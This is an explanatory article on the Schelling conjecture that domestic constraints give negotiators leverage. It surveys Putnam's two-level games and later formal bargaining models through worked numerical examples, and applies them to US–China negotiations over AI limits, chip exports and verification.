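# Domestic constraints as bargaining leverage in AI negotiations: the Schelling conjecture and its evidence

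## What the Schelling conjecture claims

The Schelling conjecture holds that, in bargaining between governments, a negotiator gets better terms when she is constrained at home. Suppose two countries are negotiating a treaty and one negotiator says, "I would accept, but my senate will not." If the other side believes her, it can either offer more or go without a treaty, and it should offer more as long as it prefers a treaty on the senate's terms to no treaty. A negotiator without this constraint cannot credibly say the same, because the other side knows she could accept the worse offer and can wait for her to do so.

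The conjecture is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who made the argument in the 1950s. Macartan Humphreys writes in *Strategic Ratification* that the political scientist Helen Milner coined the name in 1997. "Conjecture" is a fair word because Schelling argued from examples and proved nothing about legislatures, and theorists who later tried to prove the claim found that it holds only under some conditions.

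### Schelling's argument

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, dealt only with what he called the distributional side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other. There is usually a range of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. Each would concede rather than lose the bargain, and each knows this about the other, so the logic of the situation doesn't favor any one price. The haggling ends when one party concedes because he thinks the other will not. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can make himself unable to concede. This is why Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", the paradox for which people remember the essay.

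Schelling gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows he would pay more, so announcing that $16,000 is his limit doesn't help him. If he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The limit is now real, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

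People don't buy houses this way, and Schelling quickly turned to institutions that have the same effect. A board of directors may authorize a buyer's agent to pay no more than $16,000, and the board may be unable to meet again for months. The United States government is in a similar position when it negotiates over tariffs or foreign aid. If the executive branch is free to make any deal it can, foreign governments may expect it to concede rather than break off the talks, and it may end up conceding. But if a law fixes the American position, and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change the law, the position is firm.

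The argument depends on two conditions. First, the other side has to see the constraint; otherwise, Schelling wrote, the negotiator has given up flexibility for nothing. Second, nobody must be able to undo it before the talks end. The seller of the house could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, a foreign government could court the senators directly or wait for the next session. A constraint of this kind moves the bargaining to someone else, and it helps only to the extent that they are harder to reach, or less willing to give way, than the negotiator.

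Schelling acknowledged the tactic's risks. Both sides can use it, and if the buyer has bound himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, there is no sale, although any price in between would have suited them both. Even one side acting alone may commit to a position that the other is unable to accept. Neither party can be sure how strong a commitment is. Schelling also remarked, without elaborating, that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to let public opinion bind them. He made the same case in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability" to concede.

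### Putnam's two tables

Schelling mostly treated the constraint as a device, something like the bet. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described the people who impose it. He modeled international negotiation as a two-level game in which each national leader sits at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with party leaders, legislators, government agencies and interest groups. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. For analysis, Putnam split the process into two stages. The negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each takes it home for ratification.

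Ratification here means any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. The textbook case is the two-thirds vote of the United States Senate on a treaty, but Putnam meant the term more broadly. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification does not require democracy. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. A ratifier is any person or body whose consent the negotiator needs at home, whether a senate, a ministry or the leadership of a ruling party.

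Ratifiers can approve or reject a deal but cannot amend it, because the other country must approve the identical text and any change reopens the talks. So they compare the deal with the no-deal outcome, not with the deal they would have liked. A country's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that its ratifiers would approve. It shrinks when the voting rule gets stricter or when the ratifiers have little to lose if the talks fail. Because large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States have little to lose, Putnam expected them to sign fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they do sign.

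He drew the consequences on a line marked with letters, which this example replaces with numbers. The line runs from 0 to 100 and shows the percentage of the gains that goes to country Y. Y's ratifiers will accept any share of 20 or more, and country X's ratifiers will accept any deal that gives Y 80 or less. Both sides would therefore ratify any deal that gives Y between 20 and 80, and if the negotiators split the difference, Y gets 50.

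Now Y requires a larger majority for ratification, and its ratifiers reject any deal that gives Y less than 40. This rules out only deals that are poor for Y. X's ratifiers still reject anything above 80, so the range runs from 40 to 80, and splitting the difference gives Y 60. Y then requires unanimity, which raises its minimum to 90. No deal can pass in both countries, and the talks fail, even though both negotiators might have been happy with 60.

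A smaller win-set thus brings a better share and a higher chance of no deal, and the two effects come from the same cause. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on the odds. Take a negotiator who values failure at zero and who trades a certain 50 for a probable 60: she comes out behind once the chance of failure passes one in six. (Splitting the difference is only a convenient assumption, too. If Y was going to get 60 anyway, raising its minimum from 20 to 40 may have changed nothing.)

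In real talks nobody knows exactly where the limits lie, which creates a further danger that Putnam called involuntary defection. A negotiator may fully intend to keep an agreement, but her government may fail to carry it out because its ratifiers refuse it. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised duties on certain imports, but Congress did not ratify the change. Episodes like this make other governments warier. They may insist that a negotiator secure some room at home before talks open, which removes much of the leverage the constraint was supposed to provide.

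So a negotiator who wants to profit from a domestic constraint must convince the other side that she is too weak at home to concede more, but strong enough to deliver what she has already conceded. Putnam described the Americans doing this before the Bonn economic summit of 1978. They worked to persuade their partners that President Carter faced severe domestic limits on energy policy, but could carry out whatever he promised.

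The leverage also depends on the kind of disagreement at home. It is clearest when everybody in the country wants the same thing and people differ only over how much risk of failure to accept. The negotiator can then point to a hawkish ratifier, one who demands more from the other country than she would herself. But people at home may object for opposite reasons. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty, which some Americans opposed in 1919 because they thought it too harsh on the losers and others because they thought it too lenient. A negotiator in that position cannot win votes simply by getting more from the other country, and some of her own constituents may quietly favor the other side. Such division can even make agreement easier, as Putnam thought it did at the Bonn summit.

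Humphreys points out that a smaller win-set rules out some bad deals for the negotiator but may rule out good ones too. This problem hardly appears when there is only one issue, because the ratifier and the negotiator both want to move in the same direction. With several issues, it can hurt the negotiator. For instance, a legislature that refuses all foreign inspection blocks a deal in which its negotiator would gladly have accepted inspectors in return for something she valued more.

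### Having a constraint, citing one, creating one

It is easy to run these together, and the evidence on each is different.

A domestic constraint is a fact about a country's politics, whether or not its negotiators mention it. A well-informed counterpart will allow for the US Senate's two-thirds rule even if American diplomats don't bring it up. Putnam guessed that President Alfonsín of Argentina, who was weak at home, should get better terms from foreign creditors than the more secure President de la Madrid of Mexico, though he put a question mark after each name.

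A negotiator can easily claim to be constrained at home, and the constraint may be real, exaggerated or invented. An experienced British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called complaining about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The constraint may also be real while the negotiator only pretends to be reluctant. At Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to the end about the economic stimulus that other governments were demanding. Opposition inside Germany was genuine, but Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus and let his foreign partners push him into it.

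Negotiators create a constraint, or tie their hands, when they deliberately make it impossible or damaging for themselves to concede. Schelling gave the example of union officials who, before wage talks, persuade their members that management could pay $2 an hour and that any negotiator who fails to get close to it must be incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell management that they no longer control the members. National leaders do something similar with a public commitment, which is a stated demand that they would suffer politically for abandoning. This works only if the public knows both what the leader demanded and what the leader got, so a government with no such public to answer to has good reason to ask for closed talks.

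Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident. This makes the conjecture hard to test, because a president constrained by an angry legislature looks much the same from outside whether or not he provoked the anger.

### What governments bargain over in AI talks

Much of the bargaining over AI concerns AI limits, meaning agreed restrictions on developing, testing or using advanced AI, with any arrangements for checking them. Some limits apply to use. According to the American treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Others would apply to capability, or how powerful AI systems may become and how fast. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*,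 argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Inspection is a separate issue, because each side must decide how much to let the other see. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. Incident notices require less disclosure, and in September 2026 the presidents agreed to set up a channel for them (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Chip exports are the item that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, but the Americans kept them off the agenda that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The final issue is how far one side's rules reach beyond its own borders. New American chip restrictions cover overseas data centres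 where Chinese entities rent computing power, and the European Union's AI Act binds foreign companies that sell into Europe.

Schelling's argument applies more strongly to some AI negotiations than to others. In talks over chip exports, or over who must slow down and by how much, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, so a negotiator can use a domestic constraint to win concessions. A channel for incident notices mostly benefits both sides, so there is less to divide, and a negotiator who cites a stubborn legislature risks losing a useful agreement for very little gain.

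### Three questions for every case

Whether constraints actually help negotiators is a matter of evidence, and a case supports the conjecture only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did a negotiator cite a constraint to the other side?
2. Did the other side believe it?
3. Did the terms move towards the side that cited it, compared with what was otherwise likely?

Historical records usually show whether a negotiator cited a domestic constraint, but often not whether the other side believed it or conceded more because of it. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, for instance, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. These warnings don't establish whether the Panamanians believed him or whether they would have got more from a president with a compliant Senate.

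The other side's later actions sometimes show whether it believed in the constraint, for example if it began lobbying the ratifiers itself or asked for proof that a deal could pass. The comparison in the last question is the hardest part, because nobody can rerun the same talks without the constraint. Experimenters can come close by running a bargaining game with and without a ratifier, but historians have to argue for what was likely from earlier offers or similar talks elsewhere.

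The evidence should also include failed talks. If the other side believed the constraint and left the talks because of it, the constraint was credible but didn't help the side that had it. Anyone who looks only at signed agreements will miss such cases and overrate the conjecture.

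## When a known constraint helps: the formal models

In Putnam's example, negotiators split the difference between the two countries' limits, so a country improves its share each time it raises its minimum, until the talks fail. Theorists who replaced that rule of thumb with a theory of bargaining mostly found that constraints help in fewer cases. If both sides know about a constraint, it helps only when it rules out the deal they would otherwise have struck and still leaves some deal that both countries can ratify.

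### Dividing 100 points

Suppose governments A and B can share gains of 100 points if they agree, and get 0 each if they don't. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two equally placed bargainers will settle on the deal with the highest product of their gains over the no-deal outcome. If A gets x points, B gets 100 − x, so the product is x(100 − x). It is highest at 50–50, where it equals 2,500, and falls as the split becomes more unequal, to 2,475 at 55–45 and 2,400 at 60–40.

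If A now has a ratifier who rejects any deal worth less than 40 to A, the 50–50 deal still passes and still has the highest product, so the outcome doesn't change. The constraint gives A's negotiator no leverage because A would have received more than 40 without it.

If the floor rises to 60, 50–50 can no longer pass. The remaining deal closest to 50–50 has the highest product, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. B accepts because 40 is better than nothing. But if B also has a ratifier, with a floor of 45, the two floors add up to 105 and no division of 100 can satisfy both. The talks fail, even though both negotiators would have been content with 50–50.

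The pattern doesn't depend on Nash's formula. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives it from a game in which two countries take turns making offers about how to share the cost of an agreement of fixed size. They agree on the split closest to equal that both countries can ratify.

Under Putnam's rule of splitting the difference, the floor of 40 would have helped A considerably, giving it 70 if B's floor were 0. So how much a mild constraint helps depends heavily on how people actually bargain, while a severe one that leaves room for a deal helps under either rule.

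A government that would have 40 points without an agreement is in a stronger position than one whose legislature merely refuses to accept less than 40. If A would have 40 points of its own after failed talks, its gain from a deal is x − 40, and the product of the two sides' gains, (x − 40)(100 − x), peaks at x = 70.

### Legislatures, majorities and constraints on both sides

*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) is an early formal treatment of Putnam's argument. In its model, two countries divide a fixed gain, each cares only about its own share, and the ratifier votes yes or no. As long as each negotiator knows what her own ratifiers will accept, domestic constraints may or may not add to her bargaining power, but they don't put ratification at risk. Ratification becomes uncertain when the negotiator isn't sure what will pass at home. Even then, Iida found, a constrained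 negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained one.

In the 100-point example, suppose neither negotiator knows A's floor for certain, and both put a 90 percent chance on 60 and a 10 percent chance on 80. They could agree on 80–20, which A's legislature would be sure to accept, but 60–40 is better by Nash's measure, the product of their expected gains. The legislature would reject that deal one time in ten, so A's average gain would be 54, still more than the 50 it would get without the constraint. If the chance of the lower floor drops to 82 percent, 60–40 is still better by Nash's measure, but A's average gain falls to about 49, so the constraint slightly hurts A.

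Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, studied an executive who negotiates over trade barriers and needs a legislature's approval. In their spatial model, each actor has a preferred policy and is worse off the further the outcome lies from it. Without elections, a more divided government leads to more protection in the agreement, and the Schelling conjecture holds only if the legislature is not too hawkish. One reason, as with the 100 points, is that a very hawkish legislature may leave nothing that the foreign country can accept. Another is that the executive has her own preferred policy. A legislature can move the foreign country towards that policy, but a more extreme one can push the deal past it.

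They then added an election, after which the executive can no longer predict the legislature's preferences exactly. In this version, greater division at home makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country, the opposite of what Schelling's argument would imply. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, criticized their pairing of Nash's formula with a spatial model, arguing that it left no room for the compromise one should expect in real talks.

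A country's voting rule can also give it a hawkish ratifier even if its politicians aren't hawkish. *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) models a large group that sends an agent to bargain for it and then votes on the result. By requiring a supermajority, the group may win a larger share, but a minority may then reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

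For example, suppose A's senate has 100 members, each with a minimum number of points that the country must get from a deal, and these minimums run evenly from 1 to 100. A deal needs to give A 51 points to win 51 votes and 67 to win 67. Moving from a simple majority to two thirds thus raises A's share from 51 to 67 without changing any senator's minimum. But if the gains turn out to be 60 points rather than 100, A can still get 51 of them under a simple majority rule, while no deal can pass under the two-thirds rule. A supermajority rule is therefore riskier when the value of an agreement is uncertain, as it often would be for AI limits.

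Most of these models constrain only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, allowed both negotiators to face a ratifier. When both sides know the constraints, and one is high while the other is low or medium, the negotiator with the high constraint gets a better deal than if neither side had one, and the other gets a worse deal. With incomplete information, this result can reverse. If A and B are dividing the 100 points and A's floor is 60, a floor of 30 does nothing for B. The two-thirds rule therefore helps American negotiators less against a government that has a demanding ratifier of its own. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, likewise found that when both sides are constrained, the terms tend to be fairly equal.

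Governments that understand this may try to raise their floors before the talks open. If either country sets a floor of 60 first, the other's best reply is a floor of 40. Harstad points out that many divisions are possible. If the countries are slightly uncertain whether their floors are compatible, and that uncertainty shrinks towards zero, they end up at the equal split they would have reached without ratifiers. If substantial uncertainty remains, the talks can break down, because each country has an incentive to raise its floor even at some risk of failure.

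### A ratifier who can wait

In all these models, as in Putnam's, ratifiers compare a deal only with having none, so a ratifier who prefers every deal to none has no effect. This assumption fits a vote that ends the matter, but a legislature that rejects a treaty may well see a revised version later. A ratifier who expects this has a reason to refuse a deal she finds acceptable. Humphreys modeled this possibility and found that even a ratifier who prefers every deal to none can help a negotiator.

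In this version of the 100-point example, A has a ratifier who would prefer even 1 point for A to nothing. The negotiators take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of whatever they eventually get by a tenth. Without a ratifier, the side making the offer keeps about 53 points and gives the other side about 47. The other side accepts because waiting a round to make its own offer would get it 53 points, which are worth only about 47 now.

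Now suppose A's ratifier receives a small part of A's share and is more patient than the negotiators, so that she values a payoff only a twentieth less for each round of delay. If B offers A 47 points, A's negotiator would accept, but the ratifier would rather wait for the 53 points that A can get next round, which are worth 50 to her now. So B has to offer more.

Since B now keeps less when it makes the offer, it has less to gain by refusing A's offers, and A can ask for more than 53. The ratifier then has even more to gain by waiting, so B has to raise its offer again. In Humphreys' formula, these increases stop when B offers A about 66 points and A asks for about 69. B is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, and the impatience of A's own negotiator no longer weakens A's position.

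A floor of 60 gained A 10 points but risked leaving no deal. The patient ratifier gains A more and, in the model, adds no risk. The two sides agree on the first offer because everyone knows what the ratifier will accept and nobody offers less.

Humphreys proved a general version for any number of issues and a wide range of preferences. It requires that everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any deal to none, and that neither negotiator can propose the deal she likes best, because the other would reject it. Under these conditions, if the ratifier likes one negotiator's offer enough to wait for it, that negotiator gets a better deal no matter who makes the offer, and the other gets a worse one. A's ratifier would help B if she preferred B's offers, because the proof doesn't require her to favor her own country.

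The ratifier also has to care which deal she gets. If two selfish negotiators divide all the points between themselves, she gains nothing by blocking a deal, so she has no effect. In the example, she also has no effect if she is no more patient than A's negotiator. This could matter for AI talks, because a legislature that wants limits in force before the next generation of systems arrives is not a patient ratifier, and the other side has little reason to raise its offer to win its approval.

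#### When the ratifier hurts her own side

The main exception is when negotiators are very impatient and the good is hard to divide. If they lose enough by waiting, a negotiator can propose exactly what she wants and the other will accept. Each then offers the other more than the minimum the other would accept, and a ratifier who demands changes can leave both negotiators worse off.

Humphreys gives an example with two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Negotiator 1 wants the first issue at 1, negotiator 2 wants it at 0, and both want the second issue at 0. The ratifier wants both issues at 1 and is far more patient than either negotiator. Without the ratifier, negotiator 2 proposes 0 on both issues, and negotiator 1 accepts rather than wait. The deal is worth 9 to negotiator 1 and 10 to negotiator 2.

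The ratifier would rather wait for negotiator 1's proposal, which at least gives her what she wants on the first issue. To win her over now, negotiator 2 moves a little on the first issue, to 0.13, and much further on the second, to 0.42. The second move hurts negotiator 1 much more than negotiator 2. The deal is now worth about 8.3 and 9.7 to the two negotiators, so both are worse off, even though the ratifier was supposedly on negotiator 1's side.

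The same problem can arise in a milder form with patient negotiators. In another of Humphreys' examples, a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is more extreme than she is on the issue that divides the two countries. But she is worse off if the ratifier disagrees with her about something on which the two negotiators agree, because the other side can then win the ratifier's vote with a concession that does nothing for her. For example, governments A and B might disagree about how far each must limit its AI developers, while both negotiators are content to leave export paperwork alone. If A's legislature cares a lot about the paperwork, B can offer new paperwork rules and keep its position on the limits.

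None of this can happen in a model with a single issue, which was Humphreys' main complaint about the earlier literature. Even models with several issues often restricted negotiators to the deals that would be efficient without a ratifier, in effect assuming that negotiators don't think ahead. When a ratifier has to approve the deal, the best available compromise may lie outside that set, as it did when negotiator 2 moved on the second issue. Humphreys took this point from Dai's *Political Regimes and International Trade* (2002), which replied to an influential argument that pairs of democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do. Dai found that this depends on what the decision makers in each country want.

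Humphreys' own result is also limited, because it covers only ratifiers who would be worse off if the talks failed. If a legislature would rather have no treaty than a bad one, the floors return, and so does the risk that no treaty meets them all. He used this to explain a later model by Tarar, from 2005, in which constraints help presidents but can harm the leaders of parliamentary governments. The harm came from giving ratifiers an attractive fallback if they refused. Without that fallback, constraints had no effect on a parliamentary leader's bargaining.

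### Who in the country gets the gains

The models so far treat a country's share as a single number, but legislators represent places and industries that gain or lose separately. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, modeled two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each with its own supermajority rule, and let the gains be spread unevenly within each group. In their model, a group's total share rises with its supermajority threshold and does not depend on its size.

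This is because a foreign government needs to satisfy only enough members to get the deal through. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of the Senate were enough, Canada could offer a deal that was good for 26 states and ignore the other 24. Under the two-thirds rule, it has to attract 34 states. If each state wanted one point for its votes, Canada would have to give up 34 points instead of 26 for the same treaty. In the actual model, what a member will accept depends on what she expects to get if the deal fails, so a member who can easily be left out next time settles for less. A higher threshold makes her harder to leave out and also spreads the gains more equally within the group.

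This mechanism differs from the one in Haller and Holden and doesn't require any senators to be hawks. Even if all the senators want the treaty, the supermajority requirement makes it harder for a foreign government to play them off against each other.

Delegation has the opposite effect. Sethi and Yoo found that if only a subgroup can influence the group's proposals, the group gets less in total, because members outside the subgroup know they can't shape a better deal and will accept a worse one. The University of Utah gives the example of the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The Americans got a larger share of the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more of the Colorado, which mattered most to farmers in California. Important parts of the negotiation had been delegated to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman was from Texas. Mexico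 could exploit this only so far, because the treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show what terms the Americans would have got without the committee.

Schelling recommended delegation as a bargaining tactic, and in models that follow him, a country gains by choosing a representative who is more reluctant to make a deal than the country is. This is consistent with Sethi and Yoo's model, where the country loses because it has shut some of its own members out. If a few senators from technology states negotiated an AI treaty, the country could gain or lose, depending on whether those senators were tougher than their colleagues or merely better placed to look after their own states.

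### When voters can replace the negotiator

Many countries have no serious ratification vote on treaties, and governments often find ways around the vote where one exists. A leader who doesn't need a legislature's consent may still have to worry about the next election, but in several models voters behave quite differently from ratifiers.

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, consider a foreign government that offers payments or other concessions in return for a policy. If the home government agrees, the deal remains in force after the election, but the winner can reopen it by credibly threatening to walk away. Suppose the party in power is fairly friendly to the deal and the opposition is hostile. The foreign government then has two reasons to be generous. Good terms encourage voters to keep the friendly party, which will preserve the deal, and they make any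 successor less likely to abandon it.

If the opposition controlled a ratifying chamber, the foreign government would have to offer more when the opposition became more hostile. But an opposition that only hopes to win the election may lose support by becoming more extreme. The foreign government then has less reason to fear it and can offer less. Buisseret and Bernhardt work out the conditions under which this reversal of the Schelling conjecture occurs.

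The election date also matters. Just before an election, a friendly incumbent can sign deals that would not be worthwhile on their immediate merits, because both governments want that incumbent to win. A hostile incumbent signs only when the election is not too soon and the deal is worthwhile from the start. The foreign government then keeps the whole gain, because a generous deal would persuade voters that they no longer need a tough leader.

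In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) show how much depends on the way voters judge their leaders. In their example, a foreign government can ask for a third or two thirds of the concessions it ideally wants. A dovish leader would accept either request, while a hawkish one would accept only the smaller.

If a dovish leader has hawkish voters who judge the leader's record, they will punish the leader for conceding two thirds, so a dove who badly wants to stay in office refuses. This is close to Schelling's argument, with the leader's fear of losing office in place of a senate. But if the voters are dovish and reward the leader for signing anything, the dove accepts two thirds, and the foreign government has even more reason to ask for it.

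Other voters consider which leader would do better after the election. If the two-thirds deal is in force, only the hawk can credibly threaten to leave it, and would use that threat to renegotiate the concessions down to nothing, so voters would lean towards the hawk. A dove in office can avoid this by holding out for the one-third deal, which neither leader would later abandon.

A hawk in office has the opposite problem. The one-third deal is the reasonable compromise, but signing it removes the voters' reason to prefer a hawk. Such a leader may do better by signing nothing until after the election, or even by accepting the two-thirds deal in order to withdraw from it later. Melnick and Smith consider this last option less plausible in practice, and most politicians do seem unlikely to try it. The incentive to sign nothing is more realistic, so a hawkish leader close to an election may hinder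 an AI agreement without giving their country any bargaining leverage.

### Agreements that benefit everyone

Dividing 100 points is a reasonable model of talks over chip exports. It fits less well when the total gain depends on how much each country does and each benefits from the other's efforts. Economists call this kind of benefit, which nobody can be excluded from, a public good. The usual example is cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Some AI limits would be similar, for instance if careful testing in one country reduced the risk of an accident that could harm people in every country.

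Harstad's simple model shows what a ratifier does here. Suppose each unit of effort by either country gives each of them 10 points. A country that makes x units loses x²/2 points, so it loses more with each further unit. On its own, A stops at 10 units, because with one more it would lose more than the 10 points it gains, and it ignores the 10 points B would gain. B does the same. If the two negotiate as equals, each makes 20 units and ends up 50 points better off than when acting alone, so the total gain is again 100 points, split equally.

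Now suppose A's legislature sees an extra cost of 8 points in every unit that A makes, perhaps because it listens to the companies that would have to do the work. It would rather have no deal than 20 units from each side. Among the deals it would pass, the one with the highest Nash product has A making about 18 units and B about 19. By the negotiators' own reckoning, A's gain rises from 50 points to 62 and B's falls from 50 to 35. Schelling's advantage is real, but total effort has dropped from 40 units to 37, and the combined gain from 100 points to 97. (With an extra cost of 5 points or less per unit, the legislature would have passed the original deal and changed nothing, like the floor of 40.)

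B could do more to make up for A, but each further unit costs B more than the last, and B has already lost part of its gain. More general two-level models of climate contributions give similar results. If the agreement has to pass a legislature, contributions do not exceed the level that governments would choose without one, but they can exceed that level if the government has to win an election instead.

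A legislature that votes on a finished agreement can only accept or reject it, so one that cares more about safety than the executive does will usually pass a weak agreement because it is better than none. Voters who want more safety can replace a government that delivers too little. A legislature that is able to wait, like the ratifier in Humphreys' model, might also hold out for a stronger agreement, but it would have to accept having no limits in the meantime.

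A domestic constraint can help a country take on less of the burden of an agreement, but it is a poor way to get strong limits. If American negotiators say that the Senate won't accept demanding tests for AI developers, and Chinese negotiators believe them, American companies may face weaker requirements, but people in both countries will have less protection. That is a success if the negotiators wanted limits that required little of their own country, but not if they wanted effective ones, so it can't be judged only by which side conceded more.

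Uncertainty about ratification adds to the problem, because negotiators who don't know what each legislature will accept may aim lower to improve the odds that every country ratifies. But Harstad notes that a less ambitious agreement is easier to join, so more countries may take part. A modest testing standard that twenty governments adopt could do more good than a strict one that only two adopt.

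Ratifiers can be more useful once an agreement is in force. Each government is tempted to let the others do the work, and its partners know this. Harstad shows that a government's promise is more credible when several people at home must all consent before it can break the agreement, because at least one of them is likely to want to keep it. This works only if their consent is needed to leave the agreement as well as to join it. If a president can withdraw alone, requiring the legislature's consent to join makes the agreement harder to reach but no more reliable.

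## When a constraint is exaggerated or self-made

A constraint helps a negotiator only if the other side believes it is real. But if citing a constraint helps, a negotiator who has none will claim one too, and the other side knows this.

Suppose B makes A a final offer on how to divide 100 points. If A's negotiator is free to decide, she will accept 40. If her legislature has to approve the deal, A must get at least 60. She says the legislature has to approve it, and B thinks this is true with probability p. If B offers 60, A accepts in either case and B keeps 40. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when the claim is false and gets nothing when the claim is true, for an average of 60(1 − p). B therefore does better on average by offering 40 whenever p is below one third.

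At p = 0.2, the low offer brings B 48 points on average, so B makes it anyway, despite A's claim. A negotiator who was bluffing accepts the 40 points, but an honest one has to refuse, and the talks fail, although both countries would have preferred 60–40 to nothing. In that case the constraint has hurt A, which would have got 40 points without it. At p = 0.5, the low offer brings B only 30 points on average, so B offers 60, and a bluffer gains 20 points by lying.

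Nothing A's negotiator says changes p, because she would say the same thing with or without a constraint. B has to form its belief from other evidence, such as A's constitution or what happened to A's earlier treaties. The size of her demand also matters. If she says that the legislature insists on 50, B gives way once p exceeds one sixth, because it loses only 10 points by doing so. If she says 80, p has to exceed two thirds, so a negotiator whose claim is doubtful does better to demand less.

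In Tarar's model of two constrained negotiators, incomplete information can also reverse the Schelling conjecture. In one equilibrium, agreement comes so late that both sides are worse off than if neither had been constrained. But uncertainty doesn't always remove the advantage of a high constraint, just as B still offers 60 in the example when p is above one third.

### Holding out as proof

Most talks allow more than one offer, so a negotiator can back up her claim to be constrained by refusing one. Suppose B can make a second offer if A rejects the first, but the delay reduces what each side gets by a tenth. B thinks there is an even chance that A's constraint is real.

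B can now open with 54. A negotiator who is free to decide accepts, because the 60 points she might get by holding out would be worth only 54 to her a round later. A constrained negotiator has to refuse, which convinces B that her constraint is real, so it offers her 60 in the next round. Although she was honest, the delay reduces the value of her 60 points to 54. B gets 41 points on average this way, slightly more than the 40 it would keep by offering 60 at once. If delay didn't make points worth less, a bluffer would hold out just as long as an honest negotiator, and B couldn't tell them apart by their refusals.

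*Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak 2022) shows that very little uncertainty is enough to cause such delays. In its model, two leaders bargain over a policy, and the public leans towards one of them. If that leader concedes too much, rivals will use the compromise against her in the next primary, so a deal beyond a certain point is worthless to her. When both leaders know which way the public leans, they immediately agree on terms just good enough for her to accept.

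Basak then adds a small probability that a leader doesn't know. The other leader can now exaggerate how badly her own supporters would take a compromise, hoping that her opponent is uninformed and will give in. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. In any given setting, the exaggeration disappears as the probability of ignorance approaches zero. But for any fixed probability, however small, a leader may keep holding out even though she knows that the public is against her, if one side's supporters are intolerant enough of compromise.

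Basak's main example is two politicians in the same country, who read the same polls. A foreign government probably knows less about a country's voters than a domestic rival would, so governments should have more room to exaggerate their constraints to each other.

### Committing in public

A leader who cannot prove that she has a constraint may be able to create a visible one by making a public commitment. If she then settled for less, she would suffer political damage at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) measures this cost as the difference between what a settlement gives an ordinary citizen and what it is worth to the leader.

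Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modeled this tactic in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). In their model, leaders may publicly announce demands before the talks, then take turns making offers. A leader who accepts less than she demanded suffers a penalty that grows with the shortfall. Her public demand gives her leverage because the other side has to offer more before she will accept a deal. When both leaders face similar penalties, though, each does better by making a high demand whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had made one.

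A simple version with 100 points shows why. Suppose a leader loses half a point at home for each point she falls short of her public demand. With no public demands, the two sides split the points equally. If only A demands 60, the deal with the highest Nash product is 60–40, so A gains 10 points and loses none at home. If both demand 60, neither has an advantage and they settle on 50–50. But each is 10 points short of her demand and loses 5 at home, which leaves her with 45.

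A's leader does better by making the demand whatever B's leader does. She gets 60 instead of 50 if B's leader stays silent, and 45 instead of 40 if B's leader also makes a demand. The same is true for B's leader, so both make demands and get 45 each, when they could have had 50 each by staying silent. Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this as a reason for secret negotiations, which allow both leaders to avoid this outcome.

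The example is harsh because it allows only one public demand, 60. A leader who could pick any number would do better to demand something she can get. Dutta (2012) explains in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* that the economist Abhinay Muthoo had already shown that, in a related model, the two demands add up to exactly the amount being shared, so neither side has to back down. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's version, the loss disappears only as the leaders become perfectly patient.

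#### Demanding too much

Dutta's own model has no further rounds of offers. Each side announces a demand, and if the demands clash, each must either stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, there is no deal. If both leaders face a penalty of one point for every point they concede, A may end up with any share between about 33 and 67. If the penalty for A's leader is three points and the penalty for B's is still one, A gets between 60 and 80. A higher penalty for backing down makes a leader stronger, as Schelling argued.

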